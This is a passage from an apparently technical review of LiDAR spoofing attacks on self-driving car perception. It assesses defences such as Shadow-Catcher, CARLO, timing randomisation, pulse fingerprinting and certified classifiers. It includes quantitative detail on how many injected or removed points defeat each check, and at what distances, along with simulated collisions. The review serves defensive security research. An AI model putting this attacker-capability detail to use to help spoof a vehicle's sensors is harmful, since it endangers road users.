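l = d × h / (H − h)

Here H is the height of the sensor, h the height of the object and d the distance to the object's far side. KITTI's sensor is 1.73 metres above the road, so a child 1.2 metres tall and 6 metres away casts a shadow about 14 metres long. A car 1.5 metres tall whose far end is 10 metres away casts one about 65 metres long. The formula gives no finite length for anything as tall as the sensor, such as a van, so the sensor's range has to set the limit.

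The researchers compared these predictions with the 597 shadows they had drawn by hand. The median overlap was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Some predicted shadows were too large because a detector's box is usually a little bigger than the object inside it.

Flattening the whole scene onto the map also made tree branches, signposts and tall objects further back appear to lie inside the shadow. The researchers therefore tried counting only points close to the ground, and a slice 20 centimetres high worked best. In practice, the check tests whether the LiDAR recorded points on road surface that the object should have hidden.

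### How the check weighs stray points

Real shadows are not always empty. The predicted outline may be slightly wrong, and a few points may come from other objects. A rule that demanded a completely empty region would reject many real objects, so the software gives each stray point a weight based on its position:

w = 0.5^(s / α) × 0.5^(m / α)

The value s runs from 0 at the edge nearest the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and m runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls. Points near the object and the centre line count most, because an error in the outline is unlikely to explain them.

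The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (average w − w_min) / (1 − w_min)

Here w_min is the lowest possible weight, which belongs to a point in a far corner. If α were 1, w_min would be 0.25. A point halfway along the shadow and halfway out to the side would have a weight of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.33. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2, so a region whose stray points averaged a weight of 0.5 would fail the test.

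Because the score is an average, it does not measure how many points the region contains. The researchers acknowledge that a single point in the most heavily weighted place could trigger the alarm. An attacker might exploit this to make the vehicle treat a real object as suspect, so the check has another stage.

### How many points it takes to discredit a real object

When a shadow fails the test, a classifier distinguishes false objects from real ones that have had points added behind them. It uses the number of clusters of points in the shadow region and the average number of points per cluster. The road behind a false object is still largely visible and forms many clusters. In the researchers' data, 86% of 2,202 real shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4% of 543 shadows behind false objects.

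They trained six types of classifier on four fifths of these shadows and tested them on the rest. The one they chose was about 96% accurate. It could also correct some mistakes from the scoring stage, since it would still classify a real object as real if there were a few stray points behind it.

The researchers then considered an attacker who knows how the classifier works and wants it to reject a real object. Starting from an empty shadow, they calculated which combinations of clusters and density the attacker could produce with different numbers of injected points. No number below 200 was enough to make the classifier label the object as false.

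This result is encouraging for a check that could otherwise create a new danger, but it leaves no margin, because the threshold equals the largest number of points the researchers assumed an attacker could inject. The calculation also starts from a shadow with no clusters. About one in seven real shadows already had some, and the researchers note that these give an attacker an opening. They derived the result from the classifier's boundary and did not test it by adding points to scenes, either in software or with a laser.

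### Results, and a weaker reproduction

To test the check on false objects, the researchers took points from a real car, pedestrian and cyclist in KITTI and reduced each set to at most 200 points within 10°. They placed each set 5 to 8 metres ahead in 200 scenes, which made 600 test scenes, and removed the points behind it, as a real attack would.

The scoring stage was 94% accurate, flagging 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagging 6.9% of the real ones. It did about equally well on all three object types, and clearly better than CARLO on pedestrians. Most of the false objects it missed stood where the sensor had recorded no road surface anyway, so there was nothing behind them to see. Most of the false alarms occurred when a larger object stood behind a real one.

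The 120 hand-marked scenes contained about five objects each. At a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object, if errors were independent, the shadow check would wrongly flag at least one real object's shadow as suspicious in about 30% of such scenes, before the classifier corrected any errors.

The check took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor. The researchers describe this as at least 2.17 times as fast as CARLO, but they compared their slowest case with CARLO's slow test, which CARLO seldom runs. The claim therefore does not hold for typical use.

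Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the check from its description and got weaker results, even for isolated false cars close to the vehicle. They give several reasons for the difference. The original test used KITTI's hand-labelled boxes, which are more accurate than a detector's, and an inaccurate box puts the expected shadow in the wrong place. The original researchers had also tuned their settings on the same scenes they used for testing, and the 600 scenes contained only three different sets of false points.

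The check did much worse when false points lay in line with a real car. Across four camera-LiDAR detectors, between 58% and 91% of the successful attacks still worked after Hallyburton and colleagues added the check. It also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. The attack itself may have caused some of those rejections, because the false points were 5 to 16 metres behind the real car and so probably in its shadow. Even so, these rates are too far above the original 6.9% to trust that figure for a working vehicle.

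The same group later used shadows for the opposite purpose, to find real objects that an attacker has hidden. An object that the detector misses still blocks pulses, so its shadow can reveal it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that searches for unexplained empty regions and traces each one back to the obstacle that caused it. The method also requires a dense view of the road, since a gap between two distant scan lines looks empty whether or not anything is there.

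### Where the budget meets the density

As with CARLO, the evidence of spoofing shrinks as the attacker controls more of the firings that a real object would block. If a real object would block only 200 firings, an attacker who can inject 200 points can remove all the returns from behind the fake object, and the shadow looks real. The check can therefore work only where the sensor's points are dense enough that a real object would block more firings than the attacker can spoof.

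*Shadow-Catcher* locates this crossing by counting KITTI points at different distances. The count drops to about 200 at 10 to 15 metres for a pedestrian, 15 to 20 metres for a patch of road 2 metres square, and 20 to 25 metres for a car. The researchers took the near end of the pedestrian range, 10 metres, as the effective distance, which they call conservative. For cars alone, the same reasoning would give about 20 metres.

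They inferred the 10-metre limit from the point counts rather than measuring it. All their false objects were 5 to 8 metres away, so the tests do not show how detection declines between 8 and 10 metres or farther out. It probably declines gradually, because a pedestrian's point count varies with size, clothing and posture, and because an attacker who falls slightly short leaves only a few stray points, which the check might treat as noise.

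The shadow check's 10-metre range covers the case that worried the researchers most, a false obstacle appearing right in front of the vehicle, but it is too short for much of ordinary driving. A car at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 20 metres just to brake, so its software has to react to objects well beyond that range. At the same braking rate, a car can stop within 10 metres only at about 42 kilometres an hour or less.

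The limit also depends on how many points the attacker can inject. For each number of points, the table shows the furthest distance range in which the average KITTI count is still higher. These ranges are calculated from the published counts, not from a test of the check.

| Points the attacker controls | Ground patch | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20–25 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 25–30 m |
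| 200 | 10–15 m | 10–15 m | 10–15 m | 20–25 m |
| 400 | 5–10 m | 5–10 m | 5–10 m | 15–20 m |
| 1,000 | 0–5 m | 0–5 m | 0–5 m | 5–10 m |
| 2,000 | none | none | none | 5–10 m |

With 2,000 well-placed points, an attacker could match an average pedestrian or cyclist at any distance. Sato and colleagues have injected more than 6,000 into a VLP-16, though over a much wider angle than a pedestrian fills. They list Shadow-Catcher among the defences whose central assumption no longer holds on that sensor. They did not test it against their own attack, so the point counts are strong but indirect evidence against the defence.

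The original analysis also combines a budget measured on the VLP-16 with densities from KITTI's sensor, which has four times as many channels. A VLP-16 would return 200 points from the back of a car at about 10 metres, and from a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall at about 6 metres, according to the formula for an upright surface. The effective distance for pedestrians on the VLP-16 would therefore fall inside the 5 to 8 metres that the researchers tested on KITTI.

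Heavy rain can shorten the effective distance further. The check relies on finding road points in places that a real object would shadow, and rain can remove most of the road from the point cloud.

### What higher resolution would change

The researchers suggested that the shadow check would work at greater distances with a 128-channel sensor such as Velodyne's VLS-128. A sensor with more channels returns more points from the same region, so an attacker has to control more of them to produce a convincing shadow. They added that this benefit lasts only while spoofing does not keep pace with the sensor's resolution.

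The published counts allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If the density doubled at every distance and the budget stayed at 200 points, the ground patch at 20 to 25 metres would return about 206 points instead of 103. The ground crossing would therefore move from the 15 to 20 metre range to the 20 to 25 metre range. A pedestrian would drop to about 200 points at 15 to 20 metres instead of 10 to 15. These figures are also calculations, not experimental results.

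The gain is modest because density falls so quickly with distance. For upright objects, the inverse-square relation gives:

crossing distance ∝ √(density / budget)

Doubling the point density extends the distance at which the shadow check works by about 41%, and it takes four times the density to double that distance. On a flat road, where the point count falls faster with distance, doubling the density extends the distance by only about 26%.

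If the attacker's point budget doubles along with the sensor's point density, the shadow check stops working at the same distance as before. If the budget grows faster than the density, the check works over a shorter distance than it did with the older, less dense sensor. The case for higher resolution therefore depends on the budget staying fixed, and the researchers offered little evidence for that. They noted that hardware limited how many points attackers could inject at the time, and conceded that more channels might also create new opportunities for attack.

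### Whether "no defence" follows

The researchers conclude that "no defense would be viable" if an attacker's capability matches the sensor's point density. This reasoning is sound for checks like theirs. If an attacker controls every firing that a real car would have blocked and gives each one the distance that the car would have given it, the resulting point cloud is the same as if the car were there. Any software that receives only that point cloud must give the same answer whether the car is real or spoofed.

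That argument requires the false points to match in number, be in the right places and have plausible recorded brightness. On a smooth surface such as a car door, a careful check might reveal the placement errors seen on the VLP-16. On sensors where attackers cannot draw a chosen shape, injecting many points is not enough to produce a convincing car.

The argument also applies only to defences that use a single point cloud. Checks against earlier frames can still flag a perfect false car, and so can a camera unless the false car is in line with a real one. Guesmi and Shafique describe a defence in which several vehicles share their scans and look for discrepancies. An attacker who fooled one car would have to fool the others consistently. This helps only when another vehicle has a clear view of the same spot and its data can be trusted. None of these defences depends on the attacker injecting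 fewer points than a real object would return.

Other defences work inside the sensor, before it produces a point cloud. Yoshida and colleagues trained a network on the full waveform. It relies on sensors that measure several directions at once, as many modern ones do. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same pattern of pulses, while real reflections differ from one direction to the next. The researchers tested the network against flooding, not against a carefully drawn false car, but the principle should apply to any attack that reaches several receivers at once.

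A sensor can also mark its own light. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, each firing sends out two pulses, with a random gap between them and a random ratio of strengths. Both pulses hit the same surface and weaken equally, so the ratio stays the same, and the sensor accepts only pairs with the right gap and ratio. Under a flooding attack, the prototype kept 73% of its measurements of a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away, compared with none without the marking.

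That result is promising but preliminary. The researchers worked indoors and scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths. They applied the test to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet checked pulses as they arrive. They also say that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a different defence.

Some commercial sensors already mark their pulses in simpler ways. Sato and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving towards a parked car at 40 kilometres an hour while an attack hid the car from its LiDAR. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the car, the vehicle hit it in all ten trials with each of three sensors, including one that varies its firing times. With the Hesai XT32, which marks its pulses, the vehicle never hit the car. Later attacks have got past this kind of marking on another Hesai sensor, and stronger marking shortens a sensor's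 range. Eye safety limits the total light a sensor may send out, so dividing each firing into N pulses reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of the original, or about half with four pulses.

Defences inside the sensor arguably don't contradict the researchers' claim. A sensor that rejects foreign pulses reduces the number of points an attacker controls, so the attacker's capability no longer matches the density. On that reading, the claim is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that every such protection has already failed. It still goes too far, since earlier frames, cameras and other vehicles can expose a false object even when the attacker controls every firing that matters. The argument does rule out defences that rely on the coordinates in one frame, including Shadow-Catcher and CARLO.

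## Whether a denser sensor also gives the attacker more points

The case for higher resolution depends on the attacker being able to inject only the same number of false points when the sensor returns more points. Measurements of nine sensors by Sato and colleagues suggest that this number does not stay the same. Of the two sensors with predictable firing times for which they published counts, the one with more channels let the attacker inject more points. On several newer sensors, the attacker could inject far fewer points, or none at a chosen distance, because of how those sensors time, mark or filter their light, not because of their density.

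### Points as a share of firings

A sensor can report a false point only in a direction where it fires. The number of points an attacker controls in a frame is therefore:

N = C × (θ / Δθ) × s

Here C is the number of channels, θ the attacked azimuth width, Δθ the azimuth step between firings, and s the share of firings within θ that the attacker controls.

According to the *VLP-16 User Manual*, each of the sensor's 16 lasers fires about 18,000 times a second. At ten turns a second that makes 1,800 firings a turn, or one every 0.2°. In the indoor test at 2 metres, the attack covered 82.7° and controlled 98.5% of the firings:

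N = 16 × (82.7 / 0.2) × 0.985 ≈ 6,500

The measured count was 6,523. The VLP-32C has 32 channels and the same step. The attack on it covered 73.2° and controlled 82.9% of the firings, which gives about 9,700 points, close to the measured 9,711.

The close match proves little by itself, because the share is the number of false points divided by the number of firings. The important result is that the share stayed high when the number of channels doubled. If the attacker's equipment had capped the count at about 6,500 points, the share on the VLP-32C would have been about 56%.

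The number of points an attacker can inject grows with the number of channels because all the channels receive light through the same opening. Every firing is exposed to the attacker's light while the sensor faces the attacker, and a sensor with more channels fires more times in that period.

The spin rate also changes the count. Velodyne's *ULTRA Puck* (2018), the VLP-32C data sheet, gives an azimuth step of 0.1° at the slowest speed and 0.4° at the fastest. If the attacked width and the share stayed the same, the attacker would control about 19,400 points a frame at the slowest speed and about 4,900 at the fastest. These figures are calculated, not measured. The lasers fire at the same rate at every spin speed, so the attacker's equipment would not have to work any faster to control more points per frame.

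The VLP-32C has twice as many channels as the VLP-16 but gave the attacker only 49% more points, because the attack covered a narrower sector and spoofed a smaller share of the points in it. With only two sensors to compare, it is hard to tell whether the extra channels or some other difference in design caused this. Sato and colleagues also tested Velodyne's 128-channel VLS-128 but published no count for it.

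Total counts can also hide how many points an attacker controls on a single object. The VLP-32C's channels are closest together near the horizon, where distant cars appear. Going by the angles in Velodyne's manual, about 12 channels cross the back of a car 20 metres away and produce about 310 points, compared with about 55 on the VLP-16. The attacker's points come from the same channels, so at a share of 82.9%, the attacker would control about 260 of the 310 firings that hit the car. The denser sensor therefore doesn't necessarily favour the defender, even though the real car's count rises more than fivefold while the attacker's total rises by half.

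Some later papers state the attacker's limit as a share of points or an angle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of attacks on the software that tracks a vehicle's position, describes the strongest injection attack as controlling 99% of the points within 83°. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues let their simulated attacker alter an 80° sector.

### What a share does to the fixed-budget argument

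CARLO's fast test measures how many pulses pass through a supposed car and return from behind it. If a real car would block n firings and the attacker controls k of them, the result is roughly 1 − k / n. When the attacker controls a fixed share of the firings, k equals s × n, and so:

g ≈ 1 − s

The result no longer depends on n, so it doesn't depend on the sensor's resolution or the car's distance either. An attacker with a share of 25% lets three quarters of the pulses through, whether the real car would return 2,000 points or 200. An attacker with a share of 98.5% lets through about 30 pulses out of 2,000, or 3 out of 200. Points from the road surface could easily hide a difference that small.

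The same reasoning applies to the shadow check. With a fixed budget of 200 points, the check works up to a certain distance, and a denser sensor increases that distance. With a share close to 100%, the check fails at every distance if the attacked sector is wide enough to cover the object. With a low share, the check can keep working until the object is too far away to return enough points to judge.

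The published shares are averages over the whole attacked sector. In the removal tests on the VLP-16, the attack controlled almost every firing in the middle of the sector and fewer towards the edges. A false object in the middle would therefore have fewer gaps than the average suggests.

Higher resolution can still help against removal. An attack that removes 90% of a car's points leaves 40 if the car normally returns 400, but 160 if it returns 1,600, and many detectors would recognise a car from 160 points. This benefit disappears as the share of points removed approaches 100%. With injection, higher resolution can help the attacker. An attacker who controls 10% of the firings on a car gets 40 false points at the lower resolution and 160 at the higher one, and 160 are more likely to pass for a car.

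### A budget from one sensor and a density from another

CARLO and *Shadow-Catcher* set a 200-point budget from the 16-channel VLP-16 against point counts from KITTI's 64-channel HDL-64E.

One way to put both numbers on the same sensor is to apply the attacker's share to the HDL-64E. Sun and colleagues controlled 200 of the 800 firings in a 10° sector, or 25%. The HDL-64E makes about 3,700 firings in the same sector width, so 25% would be about 930 points. If all of them landed on the false car, g would be about 0.54 instead of 0.9.

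The other way is to count the real car's points on the VLP-16. The formula for an upright surface gives about 520 points for the back of a car 6.5 metres away, so an attacker with 200 points would lower g to about 0.6.

CARLO might still reject such a car, since a real car's g is usually much lower. But the margin is considerably smaller than in the published comparison, even for the weak attacker of 2020. The mismatch is easy to overlook because the VLP-16 was the usual target for spoofing experiments and KITTI was the usual source of labelled driving scenes.

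### Counts on newer sensors

Of the nine sensors, three are older Velodyne models and six are newer designs. Five of the newer ones vary their firing times, and the sixth, the Hesai XT32, marks its pulses. Sato and colleagues published counts for seven sensors:

| Sensor | Channels | Protective feature | Points injected | Azimuth width | Share of firings | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
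| VLP-16 | 16 | none | 6,523 | 82.7° | 98.5% | 5,358 |
| VLP-32C | 32 | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 73.2° | 82.9% | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 32 | varied timing, rare wavelength | 28 | 0.72° | 43.8% | 28 |
| RoboSense Helios | 32 | varied timing | 3,203 | 103.4° | 19.4% | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | not listed | varied timing | 19,182 | 81.7° | 79.9% | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | not listed | varied timing | 321 | 70° | 0.1% | about 206,000 |
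| Hesai XT32 | 32 | marked pulses | 113 | 34.2° | 2.1% | 113 |

The angles for the last four sensors come from the paper's removal results, because its injection results appear to list them against the wrong sensors. For example, the Horizon's attacked width in the injection results is 103.4°, which is wider than its 81.7° field of view. The removal angles also fit the counts. With a step of 0.2°, the Helios formula gives about 3,200 points for the removal angle of 103.4°, but about 1,060 for the 34.2° in the injection results.

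The first two injection counts, from the two Velodyne sensors, are for false points whose distance the attacker could choose. The other counts, from the newer sensors, are the most false points the researchers could produce, at effectively random distances.

The Horizon had the highest injection count even though it randomises its timing. Its count and share imply about 24,000 firings across an 81.7° field of view, or almost 300 per degree, compared with 80 on the VLP-16. With randomised timing, the attacker could no longer control how far away the false points appeared, but the number of points still rose with density.

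The share of points removed on the Helios looks low because the attacker's beam did not cover the sensor's whole field of view, which is unusually tall at 70°. In the middle, where cars and pedestrians appear, the attack removed about the same share of points as on the other sensors. A share averaged over the whole field of view can therefore make a sensor look much safer than it is, because an attack's success depends on the share over the object being faked or hidden.

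On the L515, the attack produced only 321 false points but removed about 206,000 real ones, so injection and removal need separate counts. One likely reason for the gap is the sensor's maximum range of 9 metres. A false return at a random distance would usually fall outside that range, so the real point disappears and no false one replaces it.

The 28 points injected into the OS1-32 give little evidence about the effect of density or timing, because the sensor uses 865-nanometre light and the attacker's laser, like those in most earlier studies, worked at 905. Sato and colleagues had no suitable laser at 865 nanometres. They suggest that a rare wavelength may protect a sensor for as long as it stays rare. The sensor also needs a filter that blocks other wavelengths. The L515 uses 860 nanometres but has no such filter, so the same attack worked on it.

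### Simultaneous firing

Sensors with many channels often measure several directions at once. The VLP-16 fires one laser at a time, the VLP-32C two and the VLS-128 eight. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so a false pulse reaches all the active receivers and each records the same distance.

When lasers fire together, one false pulse can produce a point for each, which adds to the attacker's count but makes precise shapes impossible. On the VLP-32C, one such pair has a laser pointing 7.3° below the horizontal and another pointing 0.3° above it. If a false pulse makes the lower laser report a point 6 metres away, the upper one also reports a point at 6 metres. Both points could be part of a false wall, but on a sensor mounted as high as KITTI's, only the lower one could belong to a false car, because the upper one would be above its roof.

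Sato and colleagues rate simultaneous firing as a weak defence against injection and no defence against removal. An object detector may accept false points that only roughly form a car, and an attacker who only wants to destroy an object's shape in the point cloud does not need to form a new one.

Higher density makes simultaneous firing hard to avoid. Light takes about 1.3 microseconds to travel 200 metres and back. If a sensor waited for each return before firing again, it could take about 75,000 measurements in a frame of a tenth of a second. Hesai's 128-channel sensor delivers up to 345,600 points a frame, so at that range it would have to measure at least five directions at once.

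In 2023, Sato and colleagues left simultaneous firing out of their attack model, partly because the most recent sensors they tested did not use it. In 2026, Yoshida and colleagues described it as common in modern sensors. The arithmetic supports the later description, at least for dense, long-range sensors.

### Varying the firing times

If a sensor fires earlier or later than the attacker predicted, each nanosecond of error misplaces a false point by about 15 centimetres. Sato and colleagues measured how much the firing times of five sensors varied and converted that variation into distances. They then simulated false cars whose points were scattered by those distances. The table shows how often detectors still reported a car. The KITTI column averages five types of detector, and the other columns are for versions of PointPillars.

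| Sensor simulated | Scatter in distance | KITTI, five detectors | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helios | standard deviation 1.5 m | 26% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| L515 | standard deviation 7.5 m | 9% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon | up to 45 m either way | 28% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| OS1-32 | up to 58 m either way | 31% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
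| Leddar Pixell | up to 191 m either way | 30% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |

Timing randomisation protected the Apollo version of PointPillars almost completely on four of the five sensors, but did not protect the nuScenes version at all. Results for the individual KITTI detectors also varied widely around their average. With the Helios's scatter, the attack fooled PointPillars in 2% of cases and SECOND in 54%.

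Sato and colleagues conclude that stronger randomisation protects better and recommend making it as large as possible, but their results don't show a steady improvement. For the KITTI detectors, the attack succeeded least often with the L515's moderate scatter and about three times as often with the much larger scatter of the Horizon, OS1-32 and Pixell. Perhaps a very wide scatter leaves a few points near the intended surface, which detectors classify as a distant or half-hidden car. Some of the detections may also have been accidental, because the test used the same few scenes and the same lenient definition of success as the thinning test.

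The distances in the table may also be too large. The table lists 1.5 metres for the Helios, but its firing times have a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres at 15 centimetres per nanosecond. The other four distances are also about twice what the firing times imply. If this is an error, the simulation scattered the points about twice as far as the real sensors would. The error would matter most for the Helios, because a car keeps more of its shape when its points are spread over 0.75 metres instead of 1.5.

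Even with these doubts, timing randomisation looks worthwhile. It stops the attacker from placing points at exact distances, without reducing the sensor's range or endangering eyes. It also limits how widely some threat models apply. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who synchronises with the sensor and can inject thousands of points per frame. That assumption fits a VLP-16 well, but not a sensor with strong timing randomisation.

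Removal is harder to prevent this way, because flooding does not depend on the sensor's timing. With the Helios, removal succeeded against the detectors 35% less often on average than with the VLP-16, but still worked in many cases.

### Marking the pulses

The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement. Sato and colleagues think that it varies the gap between them and accepts only returns with the right gap, although Hesai has not published the details. Flooding still produced the right gap by chance in 113 of about 5,500 firings in the attacked sector.

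Pulse fingerprinting therefore directly limits how many points an attacker can spoof, by reducing the attacker's share of the total. A sensor with twice as many channels and the same fingerprinting would presumably give the attacker about 226 points instead of 113, but still only 2% of the points on any object. That 2% is too little to hide a nearby car. The 226 points could be enough to create a fake one, since a detector may accept 100 points as a car, but the attacker would still have to put them in roughly the right places.

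Combining fingerprinting with timing randomisation did not always strengthen the defence. When Sato and colleagues added the effect of the XT32's fingerprinting to the timing randomisation tests, leaving 100 points in each false car, the attack's average success rate fell for some detectors and rose for others. On PV-RCNN it rose from 21% to 41%. The fingerprinting had removed points that were already scattered, which may have left a cleaner pattern.

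### Simulated collisions

Simulated drives towards a parked car show whether these differences affect driving. Sato and colleagues ran Apollo 7.0 in the simulator and removed points at the rates they had measured on each sensor. The table shows the number of collisions in ten trials, by the distance from the car at which the attack began.

| Sensor and attack | 10 m | 15 m | 16 m | 17 m | 18, 19 and 20 m |
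|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, timed removal | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 at each distance |
| VLP-16, flooding | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 at each distance |
| VLP-32C, flooding | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 at each distance |
| Helios, flooding | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 at each distance |
| XT32, flooding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 at each distance |

The vehicle always stopped in time when there was no attack. It also nearly always stopped when the attack began at 10 metres, probably because it was already braking by then.

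The VLP-32C did no better than the VLP-16, despite its extra channels. Varied timing didn't help much either, even though it had made removal less successful against the detectors. In one trial with the Helios, the detector briefly found the parked car from the remaining points, then lost it, and the vehicle hit the car. A detector can therefore perform noticeably better on single frames and still not prevent the crash.

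With the XT32, by contrast, none of the 70 attacks in the simulator caused a collision, even though flooding still hid the car from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of the single-frame tests. Sato and colleagues suggest that the tracking software kept following the car through the frames in which the detector missed it. In 2025, Sato and colleagues demonstrated a removal attack that overcomes pulse fingerprinting, so the zero results for the XT32 apply only to the older attack.

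### Why stronger marking costs range

Sending more pulses per measurement would make the fingerprint more complex and harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the total light. Velodyne's VLP-16 and VLP-32C are both Class 1 laser products, the category for lasers that are safe in normal use. A sensor that splits each measurement into N pulses can therefore give each pulse only 1/N of the power.

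With N pulses, the range falls to 1/√N of the original, because the light returning from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance. Two pulses would shorten a range of 200 metres to about 141 metres. The lost range matters most at high speed, when a vehicle has to detect obstacles early.

Sato and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. One is to use a wavelength that the eye tolerates better, such as 1,550 nanometres, which would allow stronger pulses. The other is to use a fingerprint that carries more information in fewer pulses.

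Manufacturers built timing randomisation and fingerprinting to stop sensors from interfering with each other, which takes much less unpredictability than stopping an attacker. Sato and colleagues reported their results to seven LiDAR suppliers and three self-driving vehicle developers. Five of the ten were investigating the report when the researchers presented the study.

### Two sensor-level defences from 2026

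The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* follows the second route by varying the relative strength of two pulses as well as the gap between them. It accepts a pair of returns only if both of these conditions hold:

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ

|measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are small tolerances. A flooding attack often produces pairs with the right gap, but its pulses are usually similar in strength, so most of these pairs fail the second condition. The design assumes that the attacker knows how the check works but cannot predict the random values chosen for each measurement. It also assumes that the receiver is not saturated, because a detector overwhelmed by light cannot measure the ratio.

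The prototype kept 73% of its measurements under attack, compared with 0% without the protection, which left the attacker with a 27% share. An average KITTI car at 20 to 25 metres returns 208 points, of which about 150 would survive, and many detectors would still recognise the car from those. At that share, a denser sensor would help because more points would survive on every object.

This early result covers only flooding. It is unclear how many false points an attacker could place at chosen distances. On a nearby car, 27% of the firings would be several hundred points.

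Yoshida and colleagues instead recover the real reflections with a neural network that compares the full waveforms from directions the sensor measured at the same time.

The researchers trained the network on simulated attacks and tested it on altered KITTI and nuScenes scenes in which flooding covered a 90° sector. They counted a point as recovered if it lay within half a metre of its original position. Without a defence, only about 3% of the points met this criterion. The table shows how the share of recovered points depended on the number of directions measured at once.

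| Directions measured at once | Points recovered, nuScenes | Points recovered, KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 73% |
| 4 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 86% | 90% |
| 25 | 86% | 90% |
| 225 | 87% | 90% |

Simultaneous firing lets one false pulse alter several points, but it also helps expose that pulse. Subtracting the average waveform alone recovered at most 45% of the points, so the network contributes a good deal to the recovery.

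The recovered scenes were good enough for some detectors but not all. On nuScenes, PointPillars reached an average precision of about 65%, close to its 70% without an attack. On KITTI, PV-RCNN reached only about 56%, compared with 75% without an attack. A network trained on KITTI recovered 59% of the points in nuScenes scenes, so the method may need suitable training data for each new sensor.

The real sensor in their tests measured 96 directions at once, and the driving tests reached about 30 kilometres an hour. The network processed almost 32 frames a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. However, it needs the full waveform, which ordinary sensors discard.

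## Guarantees proved for a fixed number of altered points

Researchers tested CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the history checks against particular attacks, so a better attack might still succeed. A certificate proves that no attack can change a classifier's answer for a given point cloud by adding, deleting or moving at most r points, wherever those points end up. Existing certificates cover at most a few hundred points on a single isolated object. There appears to be no published certificate against added or removed LiDAR points for a detector working on a full road scene.

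### What a certificate promises

The classifiers in question receive the point cloud of one object and choose a label for it from a fixed list. In *PointGuard*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2021) count the attacker's changes as follows:

d = max(|T|, |T*|) − |T ∩ T*|

T is the original cloud, T* is the altered one, and the bars denote the number of points. If an attacker moves 30 points in a cloud of 2,048, the two clouds still share 2,018 points, so d is 30. d is also 30 if the attacker adds 30 points or deletes 30.

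The largest d that a certificate covers varies between clouds because the classifier is more confident about some objects than others. A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, which is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least r altered points.

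Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit. Testing against one particular attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further.

### PointGuard: votes over random subsamples

PointGuard picks k points at random from the n points in the cloud, labels this small subsample with an ordinary classifier, and repeats this many times. It then outputs the most common label. If the attacker has altered only a few points, most subsamples contain none of them, so their labels don't change.

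The probability that a subsample misses all r altered points is:

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (1 − r/n)^k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. In the worst case, every subsample that contains a moved point switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner then loses a share 1 − q of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share. If p₁ and p₂ are their original shares, the answer is safe when:

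p₁ − p₂ > 2 × (1 − q)

Deleted points do less damage because they cannot appear in a subsample and make it vote for the wrong label. The winning label's lead only has to exceed 1 − q for deleted points, compared with C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 for added points. Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve these limits without making assumptions about the classifier.

Classifying every possible subsample would take far too long, so they estimate the vote shares from 10,000 random subsamples. Each certificate therefore has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. At ten frames a second, that would allow one wrong certificate for each object about every 17 minutes. Certifying at that rate would also require 100,000 classifications a second for each object, although each classification involves only a few points.

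### PointCert: votes over separate groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the element of chance. It divides the cloud into m groups that share no points, using a hash function to assign each point to a group. The function turns the point's coordinates into a practically random but repeatable number. PointCert then classifies each group and takes a majority vote.

An added or deleted point can therefore change only one vote. A moved point can change two, because its new coordinates may put it in another group. The number of altered points that the certificate covers is:

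t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − b) / (2τ)⌋

M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up. b is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for moved ones. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 300 groups vote "car", 60 vote for the runner-up, and a tie would go to "car". Each added point can move one vote from "car" to the runner-up. After 120 added points, the count could be 180 to 180, and "car" would still win. If the attacker moves existing points instead, the certificate covers 60 moved points.

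This guarantee is always correct, whereas PointGuard's is correct with high probability. Fixing PointGuard's random choices in advance would not achieve the same result, because in the worst case a single added point could then affect every subsample.

### Certified accuracy at different counts

The table gives published results for ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. The shares are calculated from the cloud sizes.

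| Defence | Points in the cloud | Kind of change | r | r as a share of the cloud | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | moved | 30 | 1.5% | 69.7% |
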